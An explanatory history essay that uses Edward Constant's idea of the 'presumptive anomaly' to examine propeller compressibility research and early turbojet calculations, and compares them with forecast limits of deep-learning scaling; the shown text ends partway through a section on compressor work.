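# Presumptive anomaly: the turbojet revolution and predicted limits of deep learning

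## What a presumptive anomaly is

A presumptive anomaly is a failure that theory predicts in a technology before it happens in practice. The historian Edward Constant introduced the idea in a 1973 article in the journal *Technology and Culture* and developed it in his 1980 book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution*. He drew it from the change from piston engines and propellers to the turbojet, an engine in which a gas turbine drives its own compressor and the exhaust jet provides the thrust. Constant argues that the engineers who started this change were responding to a predicted failure. Propeller aircraft were improving quickly, but aerodynamic theory indicated that propellers would work badly near the speed of sound, and a few engineers began to design an engine for speeds that no aircraft could then reach.

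Similar predictions now exist for deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. While the models were still improving, researchers projected when developers would run out of human text for training, and how large the models could grow with the available money, chips and electric power. Whether these projections play the same role as aerodynamic theory did for the turbojet depends on what counts as a presumptive anomaly.

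### Propellers, jets and the speed of sound

Propellers and turbojets both make thrust by throwing air backwards. In a piston engine, fuel burns inside closed cylinders, and the expanding gas pushes pistons that turn a crankshaft. The shaft turns the propeller, whose blades are in effect small wings moving in a circle. A turbojet burns its fuel in a continuous stream. A compressor raises the pressure of the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine, which takes out enough power to drive the compressor. The rest of the energy leaves through a nozzle as a fast jet.

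If *m* is the mass of air that passes through each second, *v₀* the speed of flight and *v* the speed of the air stream behind the engine, the thrust is approximately

F = m(v − v₀).

A propeller gets its thrust from a large *m* and a small increase in speed, a turbojet from a small *m* and a large increase. The difference matters for fuel. The useful power is thrust times flight speed, while the power that goes into the stream is its gain in kinetic energy, ½m(v² − v₀²). Dividing the useful power by the power put into the stream gives the propulsive efficiency:

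2v₀ / (v₀ + v).

At a flight speed of 100 metres per second, a propeller that speeds the air up to 120 metres per second has a propulsive efficiency of 91 per cent. A jet with an exhaust speed of 500 metres per second is only 33 per cent efficient at that flight speed, but 67 per cent efficient at a flight speed of 250 metres per second. The turbojet is therefore much more efficient on a fast aircraft than on a slow one. The formula leaves out losses at the propeller blades, which become severe at high speed.

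The Mach number is speed divided by the local speed of sound. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019), a study of superconducting computers that uses Constant's concept, puts the speed of sound at about 770 miles per hour at sea level and 20 °C. Sound travels more slowly in colder air, at roughly 660 miles per hour at 36,000 feet. An aircraft flying at 400 miles per hour is therefore at Mach 0.52 near the ground and Mach 0.61 at that height. Near Mach 1, the density of the air around a wing or blade changes sharply. Engineers call this effect compressibility; it reduces lift and increases drag.

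The tips of a propeller experience compressibility effects long before the rest of the aircraft does, because they rotate as well as move forward. If the aircraft flies at 400 miles per hour and rotation alone moves the tips at 600, the tips travel through the air at about 720 miles per hour, because the two motions are at right angles. The tip Mach number is 0.94 at sea level and 1.09 at 36,000 feet, although the aircraft is flying at little more than half the speed of sound. Propeller efficiency falls rapidly once the tips pass the speed of sound, according to *innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006), a white paper on engine technology, and propeller thrust also drops as the aircraft flies faster. Thrust drops because a piston engine delivers much the same power at any flight speed, and thrust is power times efficiency divided by speed.

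### From Kuhn's anomaly to Constant's

Constant took the word "anomaly" from the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions that defines which problems are worth attention and what an answer looks like. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gave them no reason to expect. Eighteenth-century chemists, for instance, held that a burning substance gives off a material called phlogiston, yet metals gained weight when they burned. Scientists usually treat such a result as a puzzle or a mistake, and they are usually right, but some anomalies resist explanation within the paradigm. *On the Paradigmatic Force of Anomaly* (Holland and Lande, 2019) describes Kuhn's anomaly as an exception in ordinary research that eventually forces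 a large-scale revision of its rules. In all of Kuhn's cases, the search for a new paradigm follows the troublesome observation.

Constant applied this scheme to engineers. His model centres on the community of practitioners, the people who design, build and test a given kind of machine and learn from one another how to do it. As De Liso and colleagues summarise the 1973 article, the community's paradigm is a shared way of perceiving a set of technologies and a basis for action, which the community then refines. For aero-engines of the 1920s, the paradigm was the piston engine with a propeller and the accepted ways of improving its performance.

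Most engineering, on this view, is normal improvement within a paradigm, and piston-engine aviation improved a great deal. According to De Liso and colleagues, engine power rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, and aircraft speed rose from 200 to 400 miles per hour. Drag on a given airframe grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed grows with the cube, so doubling the speed should take about eight times the power. The actual increase was close to that, though probably partly by luck, since aircraft also became larger and smoother and flew in thinner air. Airliners improved in a similar way. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2010) compares the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 with the DC-7 of 1956, Douglas's last piston airliner. Speed doubled over the series, and both range and maximum take-off weight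 grew fivefold. Such figures alone would have given an engineer little reason to leave the paradigm.

Constant distinguished two reasons a community might look for an alternative to its conventional technology. The first is functional failure, where the technology already falls short in practice. Piston engines, for example, lose power at altitude because the air is thin, and pilots could observe this on any climb. Functional failure is the closer counterpart of Kuhn's anomaly because people have observed it. The second is a presumptive anomaly, which arises when science gives engineers reason to expect either that the conventional system "will fail (or function badly)" in conditions it has yet to meet or that "a radically different system will do a much better job". Constant added, "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist; hence presumptive anomaly." De Liso and colleagues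 quote the definition from page 15 of the 1980 book and cite the 1973 article for the same idea.

The two halves of the definition require different evidence. A prediction that the conventional system will fail is about a machine engineers know well, but under conditions in which nobody has run it. A prediction that a different system will do much better concerns a machine that may not exist yet, and it can be true even if the conventional system has no limit. The turbojet case involved both predictions. Aerodynamics had become a mathematical discipline in the 1920s, and according to De Liso and colleagues, aerodynamicists concluded that flight would change violently near the speed of sound and that propellers would no longer work normally. Aircraft at the time reached at most about half that speed. Separate calculations about compressors and turbines indicated that a gas turbine could drive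 an aircraft at speeds where a propeller could not.

A predicted failure does not by itself determine which technology will replace the old one. Frenken and Leydesdorff list the alternatives that engineers used to get round the limit: rockets, turbojets, turbofans (jet engines with a large fan that moves extra air around the core) and turboprops (gas turbines that drive a propeller). The turbofan became the basis of the next paradigm in civil aviation, and turboprops still fly short routes.

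In 1984 Constant called his model "ideal-typical", in the sociologist Max Weber's sense of an artificial construct that clarifies the essential relations in a historical process without reproducing the whole process. He offered it as a useful heuristic, not as a finished theory. He developed it because he thought neither of two common explanations of invention, the unique genius and the new combination of old ideas, fit the turbojet. Since he built the model to fit the turbojet, that case cannot serve as an independent test of it. Giffard (2016), in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, interprets the history differently, putting more weight on war aims and industrial organisation.

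### The contrast with reverse salients

A better-known concept for technical trouble is the reverse salient, which comes from Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power systems. In military usage, a reverse salient is a stretch of a front line that has dropped back while the rest advanced. Hughes wrote, in a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, that as a system evolves toward a goal "some components fall behind or out of line", so that the growth of the whole slows or stops until someone takes remedial action. TU Delft's lecture slides *TDSI L3 Systems Approach* (2010) add that a reverse salient may be dormant or critical, and that different people may see it differently.

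In the early turbojet, for example, the turbine blades ran so hot that ordinary alloys slowly stretched under load, and jet engines built outside Britain in the 1930s and 1940s needed an overhaul after ten or twenty hours of running. The rest of the engine worked. Metallurgists developed better alloys, and engineers kept the design.

A reverse salient already holds the system back, and engineers respond by repairing the lagging part, whereas a presumptive anomaly does not yet hold the system back and leads them to look for a different one. The distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Compressibility threatens the whole technology for someone who builds propellers, but for someone who builds aircraft, the propeller is one component and the turbojet is its replacement. One can likewise regard a shortage of human text for training as a lagging input that developers will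 make up from other sources, or as a sign that the method itself has a limit. Both descriptions fit the same facts about the supply of text, so the choice between them depends on whether a repair exists and how well it works.

### Terms from deep learning

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that together turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. For the usual kind of network, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of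 tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the error falls as the model, the data or the compute grows. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where *L* is the average prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* that fit the results best. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as much text halves the last term, and a further tenfold increase halves it again. Each equal step of improvement therefore costs a larger multiple of what came before in absolute terms, but the curve has no break in it. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the point at which a propeller tip meets the speed of sound.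 A limit of that kind has to come from elsewhere, for example from a count of how much text people have written.

### Five conditions

Constant's definition is broad, because almost any technology will fail under some future conditions, and enthusiasts for almost any rival can find some science that favours it. A comparison between aircraft engines and language models needs a narrower test. This report therefore uses five conditions of its own, reconstructed from Constant's definition and the turbojet case.

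1. The limit follows from a theory that researchers have tested independently of the trend it would interrupt.
2. The theory gives the point at which the technology in use fails.
3. Users want performance beyond that point.
4. A calculation shows that a named alternative works there.
5. Practitioners commit resources on that basis.

A presumptive anomaly must be predicted from independent theory, not extrapolated from a trend. Physicists and engineers had studied air at high speeds in connection with projectiles and steam nozzles, so what they learned did not depend on the trend in aircraft speed records. A forecast made only by noticing that the records were rising more slowly and extending the curve to a plateau would have contained no information beyond the records themselves. Forecasts about deep learning that rest on a scaling law alone have the same limitation, because the law is a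 summary of the trend.

A presumptive anomaly must state where a technology will fail, so the general expectation that every technology has a limit does not qualify. Frenken and Leydesdorff derive such an expectation from the economist Devendra Sahal, who observed that an object cannot change in size beyond a certain point without changing in form and structure. They infer that development within any paradigm must eventually end. They may well be right, but this is little help to an engineer who has to decide whether to abandon the propeller this year. The engineer can, however, calculate a tip Mach number for a particular aircraft. The predicted point of failure can be approximate, but it must be definite enough that later experience could show it to be wrong.

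Demand matters because a limit affects only those who would otherwise cross it. The speed of sound limits the propellers of light aircraft and fighters alike, but the owner of a light aircraft that cruises at 120 miles per hour has no reason to care. Operators of short-range turboprop airliners are in a similar position. Whether a limit on language models matters likewise depends on whether users will want more than the models can do when they reach it, which is partly a question of money.

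The requirement of a calculated alternative is probably the hardest to meet. Without an alternative, a predicted limit is only a warning, and the sensible response may be to keep improving the existing machine for as long as that works. The calculation must also show that the alternative works in the range where the existing machine would fail, not only at small scale or low speed. Finally, people must have committed resources, which distinguishes a prediction that changed what engineers did from one that historians noticed afterwards. Budgets, patents and company records can show whether they did.

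The test is stricter in one respect than Constant's definition, which requires either a failing incumbent or a superior alternative, while the five conditions require both. A forecast that human text will run out, with no successor in view, could therefore be a presumptive anomaly under his definition but fail this test. The test requires both because the turbojet case had both, and conclusions drawn from it are hard to transfer to a case with only one.

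Even all five together would not make a prediction true. De Liso and colleagues apply Constant's concept to a case that turned out differently from the turbojet. From 1964 to 1983 IBM worked on a computer made of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Its basic switch was the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. The physicist Brian Josephson had described the junction in theory in 1962, and researchers at Bell Laboratories made it work in 1963. IBM hoped for computing rates up to a hundred times higher. The semiconductors then in use were improving fast and showed no functional failure, but in the 1970s physicists warned that this improvement would soon level off. As late as 1980 Wilhelm Anacker of IBM judged that the new devices could compete with the semiconductor circuits expected at the time.

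There was demand for fast computing, a calculated alternative and a very large commitment, and De Liso and colleagues conclude that a presumptive anomaly did prompt the search. They hesitate to call the project a plain failure, since Josephson junctions returned to commercial computing in the 2010s in D-Wave's machines. But the forecast that semiconductors would plateau was wrong, and De Liso and colleagues raise the possibility that IBM's project helped to make it wrong. Economists speak of a sailing-ship effect when a new rival spurs the makers of an established technology to improve it. After IBM publicly announced the Josephson computer, semiconductor firms knew they might lose the world's largest computer maker as a customer.

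## Propeller compressibility: the predicted limit and how far it moved

Engineers expected propellers to fail on fast aircraft because the blade tips approach the speed of sound well before the aircraft does. They did not know how large the resulting losses would be, and experiments from 1918 to the 1950s considerably changed their estimates.

### Why the tips reach the speed of sound first

While the aircraft moves forward at speed *V*, each blade tip also travels round a circle of circumference π*D*, where *D* is the diameter of the propeller. At *n* turns per second, rotation alone moves the tip at π*nD*. The two motions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem

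tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²).

Rotation moves the tips of a propeller 3.3 metres across at 242 metres per second when it turns at 1,400 revolutions per minute. The tips' Mach number also depends on the speed of sound, which depends only on temperature. Biermann and Hartman (1938), in *The Effect of Compressibility on Eight Full-Scale Propellers*, use a formula for the speed of sound that in metric units is about 341 × √(T/288) metres per second, with *T* in kelvins. At 6,000 metres the standard temperature is 249 kelvins (−24 °C), so sound travels at about 317 metres per second.

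When the aircraft flies at 300 miles per hour (134 metres per second), or Mach 0.42, the tips of this propeller move at 277 metres per second, or Mach 0.87. At 450 miles per hour, the aircraft is at Mach 0.63 and the tips reach Mach 0.99.

Raising the flight speed by half has raised the tip speed by only 14 per cent, because most of the tip's motion is still rotation. A designer can therefore reduce the tip speed considerably by turning the propeller more slowly. At 450 miles per hour and 1,000 revolutions per minute, the same propeller has a tip Mach number of 0.84. The blades must then be set at a steeper angle, since the aircraft travels further in each turn, and the propeller must absorb more of the engine's energy per turn. However slowly the propeller turns, its tip Mach number cannot fall below the Mach number of the aircraft.

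### The power that more speed requires

The power needed for flight grows with the cube of speed, so flying 10 per cent faster takes 1.1³ = 1.33 times the power. The engine has to supply this power divided by the propeller's efficiency. If an aircraft needs 1,000 horsepower of thrust power and its propeller is 85 per cent efficient, the engine has to deliver 1,176 horsepower. Flying 10 per cent faster takes 1,566 horsepower at the same efficiency. If the propeller's efficiency drops to 70 per cent, it takes 1,901 horsepower, which is 62 per cent more than the original 1,176.

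Near the speed of sound, the cube law for power no longer holds, because drag begins to grow faster than the square of speed. In the 1740s the British scientist Benjamin Robins fired projectiles into a ballistic pendulum, a heavy hanging block whose swing is used to measure the projectile's speed, and found that air resistance changed from a square law to a cube law near the speed of sound (Becker 1980, *The High-Speed Frontier*). If drag grows as the cube of speed, the power needed grows as speed to the fourth, so going 10 per cent faster takes 46 per cent more power. An aircraft's drag can rise even more steeply over a narrow range of speeds.

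This rise in the aircraft's own drag is a problem for any engine. Only the loss at the blades is a disadvantage specific to the propeller, and the important experiments measured that loss.

### The first experiments

By the end of the First World War, engines were so powerful and propellers so large that designers were considering tip speeds as high as the speed of sound. Becker, who later worked on high-speed research for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, credits the British researcher Lynam with first demonstrating that propellers perform poorly near that speed. Lynam ran a propeller on a stand in still air at tip speeds up to 1,180 feet per second, slightly above the speed of sound and as fast as its black walnut blades could safely turn. Thrust fell and blade drag rose. Lynam reported in 1919 that as the tips approached the speed of sound, the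 slipstream dwindled and then vanished, and the propeller appeared to draw in air from both sides and throw it out round the rim. But the tests gave no usable figures for the loss, and because the propeller had no forward speed, its efficiency in flight was still unknown.

In 1918, Caldwell and Fales, of the US Army's Engineering Division at McCook Field, instead held short pieces of blade still and blew fast air past them. To do this, they built the world's first high-speed wind tunnel, which had a 14-inch throat and a 200-horsepower motor and reached about 675 feet per second, or Mach 0.64. Although this was well below the tip speeds of the largest propellers, thick blade sections and sections at a steep angle to the air already lost much of their lift and gained drag. They called the speed at which this began the "critical speed" and the disturbed flow the "burble", terms that later researchers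 kept.

Their report did not mention the speed of sound. George de Bothezat, a theorist on loan from NACA, attributed the burble to a limit on the shear stress that moving air could bear, beyond which the flow would separate from the blade. This explanation was wrong. By the end of the nineteenth century, Ernst Mach, Lord Rayleigh and others had established that the ratio of speed to the speed of sound governs such flows, but people who measured the effect did not always connect it with this theory.

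### Reed's thin blades

In 1916 the American inventor Sylvanus Albert Reed was studying high-pitched sound with an apparatus of rapidly whirling arms when he noticed that he could make the arms very thin and sharp without their bending, because centrifugal force kept them straight. He calculated that at a tip speed of 1,500 feet per second, each ounce of metal at the tip pulls outwards with a force of about a ton. The same effect would hold a thin metal propeller blade in shape against the thrust, whereas wooden blades had to be thick to be strong.

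Reed (1922), in *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, describes three series of tests. In his own laboratory he spun aluminium propellers of 17 and 22 inches at up to 14,000 revolutions per minute with a 10-horsepower electric motor. Engineers at the aircraft maker Curtiss ran 4-foot propellers for him with a 100-horsepower aircraft engine, and the company also made full-size versions for flight. Tip speeds ranged from 700 to 1,550 feet per second. Reed put the highest at 1.5 times the speed of sound, though at ordinary air temperatures it is nearer 1.4 times. Thrust rose steadily with tip speed and showed no break at the speed of sound. When Reed set the blades flat, so that they produced drag but no thrust, the drag curve had no sudden turn there either. Becker, reviewing the same results, finds only a small deterioration just above the speed of sound.

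Reed blamed Lynam's result on the blades, which were thick with blunt edges. A blunt bullet flies well at 800 feet per second but sets up strong compression waves at 1,100, where a sharp bullet produces weaker ones. On some of Reed's propellers, the outer part of the blade was only about 4 per cent as thick as it was wide.

Reed's evidence had weaknesses. He was promoting his own invention and published few data. Most of the high-speed runs were on a stand. To imitate flight, the Curtiss engineers anchored an aeroplane in front of the test propeller and used its slipstream as a wind of about 42 miles per hour. In flight tests, an aircraft that usually reached 96 miles per hour with a wooden propeller reached 106 to 108 with one of Reed's. But he attributed part of that gain to better-shaped blade roots, which had nothing to do with the speed of sound.

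### A "tradition" about the speed of sound

Reed opened his paper by describing "a tradition general among aeronautical engineers" that a critical point existed at or near the speed of sound and set a physical limit to the use of propellers. Engineers expected something like cavitation, in which a ship's propeller turns so fast that pockets of vapour form in the water around it and its thrust collapses. Reed looked for evidence behind the belief and could find only one experiment, Lynam's. He either did not know of Caldwell and Fales's experiments or, as Becker suggests, thought their top speed too low to matter.

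If Reed was right, the best-known example of a presumptive anomaly began as professional folklore. That would be awkward for Constant's account, which credits aerodynamic science. The folklore did draw on science, since artillery research had shown that moving bodies behave differently near the speed of sound. But nobody had used that knowledge to work out how an actual propeller would behave. In 1918 an engineer could say roughly where trouble would begin, but had almost no way to tell whether a propeller would lose a tenth of its efficiency there or all of it. The prediction met the requirement of independent theory better than that of a stated point of failure.

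Reed erred in the opposite direction. He concluded that nothing in the physics of air required a critical point, and that earlier observers had mistaken a flaw in a particular blade shape for a law. Later measurements showed that thin blades also lose efficiency near the speed of sound, although they lose less and the loss begins at a higher speed.

### Douglas and Wood's measurement, and an explanation

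After Lynam's test, the British built a turbine-driven stand for 2-foot propellers and put it in a 7-foot wind tunnel, where Douglas and Wood could measure efficiency with air flowing past, as in flight. They used a wooden propeller whose tip section was 10 per cent as thick as it was wide. Losses began when the tips reached about 0.78 of the speed of sound. At a tip speed of 1,180 feet per second, or 1.08 times the speed of sound, efficiency had fallen from 0.67 to 0.36.

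Later researchers cited this paper widely and Reed's hardly at all. Becker suspects that this was partly due to presentation, because Douglas and Wood printed all their data with a detailed analysis, while Reed's paper had a cumbersome title and little data or analysis. Engineers remembered the result for thick wooden blades, which supported the tradition and made the limit look more rigid than Reed's blades had already shown it to be.

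The US Bureau of Standards, under a contract that NACA signed in 1922, produced an explanation that covered both results. Briggs, Hull and Dryden (1925), in *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils at High Speeds*, extended the work of Caldwell and Fales to nearly the speed of sound. They had no suitable wind tunnel, so they used a 5,000-horsepower air compressor at a General Electric factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, during the company's own tests of the machine. It blew a jet of air 12 inches across at up to Mach 0.95, and the researchers put small wings, 3 inches wide, in the jet. The data were good for comparing shapes but not for exact values, because nobody knew how the edge of the jet affected the flow.

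Air speeds up as it passes over a wing or blade, so it can reach the speed of sound at some point on the surface while the blade itself is still moving more slowly. They proposed that additional losses begin when this happens. If the air speeds up by 30 per cent over the thickest part of a blade, these losses should start when the blade is at roughly three quarters of the speed of sound. Air speeds up more over a thick blade than over a thin one, and more when the blade meets the air at a steep angle. These effects fitted the order in which the different sections had failed and explained why a blade only 4 per cent thick did so much better than one of 10 per cent.

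Briggs and Dryden continued the work in a smaller air jet that could exceed the speed of sound. They found that the flow suddenly broke away from the upper surface at the burble, and that the drag coefficient peaked between Mach 0.95 and 1.08 rather than continuing to rise. In *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Circular-Arc Airfoils at High Speeds*, they also tested eight blade sections with a flat underside and a cylindrical top. At Mach 0.95 and 1.08 these were more efficient than the families of sections in common use, but at Mach 0.6 the thicker ones were extremely inefficient.

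In the 1930s, John Stack and Eastman Jacobs at NACA's Langley laboratory photographed the cause of the losses. They used an optical method that shows differences in density to study air flowing past a small cylinder. Shock waves, thin sheets across which pressure jumps, appeared when the stream was moving at only about 0.6 of the speed of sound. Langley's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, called them an "optical illusion" because the stream itself was slower than sound. Later photographs of wing sections confirmed the idea of 1925. They showed a shock forming soon after the air reached the speed of sound locally, and the flow separating because of it. According to Biermann and Hartman, the shock turns much of the air's kinetic energy into heat, which appears as drag, and the higher pressure behind the shock reduces lift.

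In 1935, seventeen years after Caldwell and Fales began their tests, Jacobs presented a formula that gave the critical Mach number of a blade section from pressures measured at low speed. Engineers could now calculate the speed at which a given blade shape would start to lose efficiency, which was different for every shape.

### Why the urgency faded

Most researchers had left the subject long before Jacobs's formula. In Becker's judgement, five years of work had defined the problem and solved it for the aircraft of the time. Designers could use thin metal sections near the tips and put gears between engine and propeller to slow the rotation. Propellers whose blade angle could change in flight removed the remaining difficulty at any speed people foresaw in 1925. The fastest fighters then flew at about 200 miles per hour, and serious discussion of a 500-mile-per-hour aircraft was still eight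 or nine years away.

Very few people wrote about higher speeds. Becker found one French document from 1924 that predicted aircraft would reach Mach 0.8 or more by 1930, using a new kind of propulsion that it did not specify. The date was far too early, and without a specified engine the prediction does not meet the requirement of a calculated alternative. For everyone else in the 1920s, the limit was real but had no practical effect, because nobody was trying to fly fast enough to reach it with a well-designed propeller.

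Compressibility did matter for ordinary aircraft at take-off, when the blades meet the air at a steep angle and losses begin early. Biermann and Hartman ran eight full-size propellers, 9½ to 11 feet across, under take-off and climb conditions. Efficiency began to fall when the tips' rotational speed reached 0.5 to 0.7 of the speed of sound. At 0.8, some propellers had lost more than 20 per cent of their useful power. Thin blades lost less, but they were less efficient to begin with in these conditions, so at high tip speeds they were only about as efficient as thick ones. Thin blades, Reed's cure for fast tips, therefore helped little at take-off.

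### The NACA programme and the 500-mile-per-hour propeller

When the war made very fast aircraft urgent, engineers still disagreed about how serious the limit was. According to NACA Report 999 (Stack, Draley and colleagues, 1950), first issued as a restricted document in 1944, some took the existing data to mean that propellers might become impracticable at blade speeds only slightly above those already in use, while others read different data as contradicting this. Nobody knew the true size of the losses. Tunnel tests of blade sections tended to give results that were too pessimistic, and tests of whole propellers at high rotational speed but low flight speed gave results that were too optimistic.

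Stack's group settled the question by testing 4-foot metal propellers in Langley's 8-foot high-speed tunnel at flight speeds up to Mach 0.725. The blades tapered from about 12.5 per cent thickness near the hub to about 4 per cent near the tip, and a large streamlined nose covered the thick inner ends, which were exposed to the air on ordinary propellers. The propellers stayed 85 to 90 per cent efficient up to 500 miles per hour.

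Slow rotation made this possible. Stack and colleagues write the tip Mach number as

Mₜ = M × √(1 + (π/J)²),

where *M* is the Mach number of the aircraft and *J* = *V*/*nD* is the distance it travels in one turn of the propeller, measured in propeller diameters. Low-speed propellers work best at a *J* of about 2. At 500 miles per hour near sea level, where *M* is about 0.65, that would give a tip Mach number of about 1.2. Turning the blades to 60 degrees raises *J* to about 4, and the tip Mach number comes down to 0.83.

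Once the tip speed exceeded about 0.91 times the speed of sound, efficiency fell sharply whatever the flight speed or blade angle, by 9 to 22 per cent for each further 0.1. The threshold was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than engineers had expected from tests of blade sections, so the best theory and laboratory data available had predicted the failure at too low a speed. Air can escape round the end of a blade, which relieves the flow at the tip, but a section that spans a wind tunnel has no free end.

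Some of the credit for the improvement wrongly went to the 16-series, a new family of blade sections that Stack had promoted and that was supposed to raise the critical speed by about 50 feet per second. In December 1941 his group compared two propellers that differed only in section, and the one with the older Clark Y shape did slightly better. Stack insisted there must be an error and told Becker to find it. Becker concluded that any advantage of the new sections was too small to measure, and NACA never published the Clark Y results. The improvement had come from thin blades, covered blade roots and slower rotation. Engineers had known the value of thin blades since the 1920s.

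In a summary written soon after the war, Draley reported that the new design delayed the onset of losses by about 100 miles per hour compared with propellers in service when the programme began. He also plotted its efficiency against that of an ideal jet to show the speeds at which each was more efficient, but warned that the comparison could change because propellers had already improved so much. In further tests, a propeller of 8 per cent thickness began to lose efficiency at a tip Mach number of about 0.94, while one of 5 per cent had lost none at 0.97.

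### Where slower rotation stops helping

The next tests reached speeds at which slow rotation was no longer enough to avoid compressibility losses. In *Investigation of the NACA 4-(5)(08)-03 Two-Blade Propeller at Forward Mach Numbers*, Delano and Carmel (1949) used a more powerful drive in the same tunnel to test a propeller of 8 per cent thickness at flight speeds up to Mach 0.925. Its best efficiency at low speed was about 92 per cent. With the blades at 65 degrees, it still reached 88 per cent at Mach 0.71, or about 545 miles per hour at sea level and 470 at 36,000 feet. Above that speed, losses occurred at every blade angle, and the best efficiency at Mach 0.9 was 57 per cent.

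Their formula for the efficiency of one section of a blade shows why slower rotation stopped working. Let *t* be the flight speed divided by the speed at which rotation moves the section, and let *k* be the section's lift divided by its drag. The formula can then be written as

efficiency = (1 − t/k) / (1 + 1/(kt)).

A blade section free of shock waves might have a *k* of 20. Doubling *t* from 0.9 to 1.8, by halving the rate of rotation at the same flight speed, then lowers the efficiency only from 90 to 89 per cent. Slow rotation therefore loses little efficiency as long as it prevents shock waves. When shocks form and *k* drops to 4, the same change lowers the efficiency from 61 to 48 per cent, because much of the blade's drag now acts directly against the thrust. Above about Mach 0.8, a faster-turning propeller was therefore more efficient, even though its tips moved well above the speed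 of sound. Delano and Carmel attributed about three quarters of the gain from faster rotation to this geometric effect and the rest to a slightly better ratio of lift to drag.

Their result led designers to the supersonic propeller, whose blades move faster than sound along almost their whole length. These blades needed very thin sections with sharp edges and little or no curvature, much as Reed had proposed. The propeller could also be small. In one of Becker's examples, reducing *J* from 6 to 2 reduces the diameter from 26 feet to 12. In the mid-1950s NACA fitted a supersonic propeller to the nose of an XF-88B, a jet fighter with an additional turboprop engine to drive the propeller, and flew the aircraft to slightly above Mach 1. The table compares the results with those for the thicker blade.

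| Propeller | Flight Mach number | Best efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent thick, slow rotation (Delano and Carmel) | 0.71 | 88% |
| The same propeller, somewhat faster rotation (Delano and Carmel) | 0.90 | 57% |
| 5 per cent thick at the base, 2 per cent at the tip, in tunnels (Becker) | 0.90 | 75–80% |
| Thin supersonic propeller in flight on the XF-88B (Becker) | 0.95 | 80% |
| Thin supersonic propellers in tunnels (Becker) | 1.0 | up to 75% |

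Sweeping the blades back, as designers had begun to do with wings, was less successful. To be strong enough, a swept blade had to lean forward near the hub and backward towards the tip. NACA tested one with 45 degrees of sweep at flight speeds up to Mach 0.93. Losses began at a higher speed, but the increase was only about a quarter of what simple theory predicted. The engineers concluded that a slightly thinner straight blade would always do as well with less stress, and gave up on sweep.

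By then hardly anyone wanted the results. In 1949 T. B. Rhines of the propeller maker Hamilton Standard complained that aircraft firms were implying that "even if the [high-speed] propeller is good it is not wanted". NACA's final annual report mentioned the XF-88B flights only briefly, under low-speed aerodynamics. Becker, writing after the 1970s oil crisis, thought high fuel prices might revive interest, and they did, with the propfan, a many-bladed propeller for jet speeds.

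### Which part was physics and which was design

Designers could not remove all of the compressibility loss, because a propeller's tip always moves at least as fast as the aircraft. Slowing the rotation therefore helped only up to a certain flight speed, which was near Mach 0.7 for an 8 per cent thick blade. Shock waves form when the air over the blade passes the speed of sound, and they waste energy even on a thin blade. The best supersonic propellers were about 80 per cent efficient, compared with some 92 per cent for a good propeller at low speed. That difference of about 12 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the unavoidable efficiency loss near Mach 1, at least with the blades of the 1950s.

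The rest depended on blade design. Losses began at a tip Mach number of 0.78 on Douglas and Wood's wooden blade and above 0.97 on NACA's 5 per cent thick metal one. At Mach 0.9, changing to very thin blades with fast rotation raised efficiency by roughly 20 percentage points. The tradition was therefore wrong that propellers could not work once their tips passed the speed of sound, and Reed had good evidence against this by 1922. Propellers did work less well at high subsonic speeds than at low ones, as the weaker form of the tradition claimed. Constant's definition allows for this weaker claim, since it includes systems that merely "function badly".

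Efficiency figures also leave out strength and noise. Blades that taper to 2 per cent thickness are hard to make strong enough, and Reed's propellers, absorbing only 100 horsepower, were audible for several miles. An engineer in the late 1920s also didn't have the figures for supersonic blades, which came more than twenty years later. His best efficiency measurements were those of Douglas and Wood, in which a propeller lost almost half its efficiency just past the speed of sound. Anyone who believed aircraft would soon fly at 500 miles per hour had good reason to look for another engine, although the loss he expected was mostly specific to thick wooden blades.

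## Theoretical calculations for and against the turbojet

The losses that engineers expected from fast propellers gave them a reason to look for another engine, but they needed a separate calculation to determine whether a better one was possible. Between 1920 and 1940, competent people made such calculations several times and reached opposite conclusions, though they hardly disagreed about the physics. Their conclusions depended mainly on the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the jet's and on how much of the turbine's power the compressor used.

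### Jet speed and flight speed

Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula for propulsive efficiency by the flight speed *v₀* gives

propulsive efficiency = 2 / (1 + v/v₀),

where *v* is the speed of the jet. Suppose a jet leaves the engine at 600 metres per second. At a flight speed of 250 miles per hour (112 metres per second), the jet is 5.4 times as fast as the aircraft, and the efficiency is 31 per cent. At 250 metres per second, or about 560 miles per hour, the ratio is 2.4 and the efficiency 59 per cent.

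A good propeller had a propulsive efficiency of 85 to 90 per cent at speeds up to 500 miles per hour, so a jet could match it only at speeds where compressibility losses were already severe. But propulsive efficiency concerns only energy that is already in the air stream. An engine must first turn the heat of its fuel into that energy, which was the harder problem for a gas turbine.

### The compressor's share of the turbine's power

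The turbine in a turbojet has to drive the compressor, and only the energy left over is available for the jet. The work of both can be expressed as a change in air temperature, since a kilogram of air takes about 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin and releases the same amount when it cools by one.

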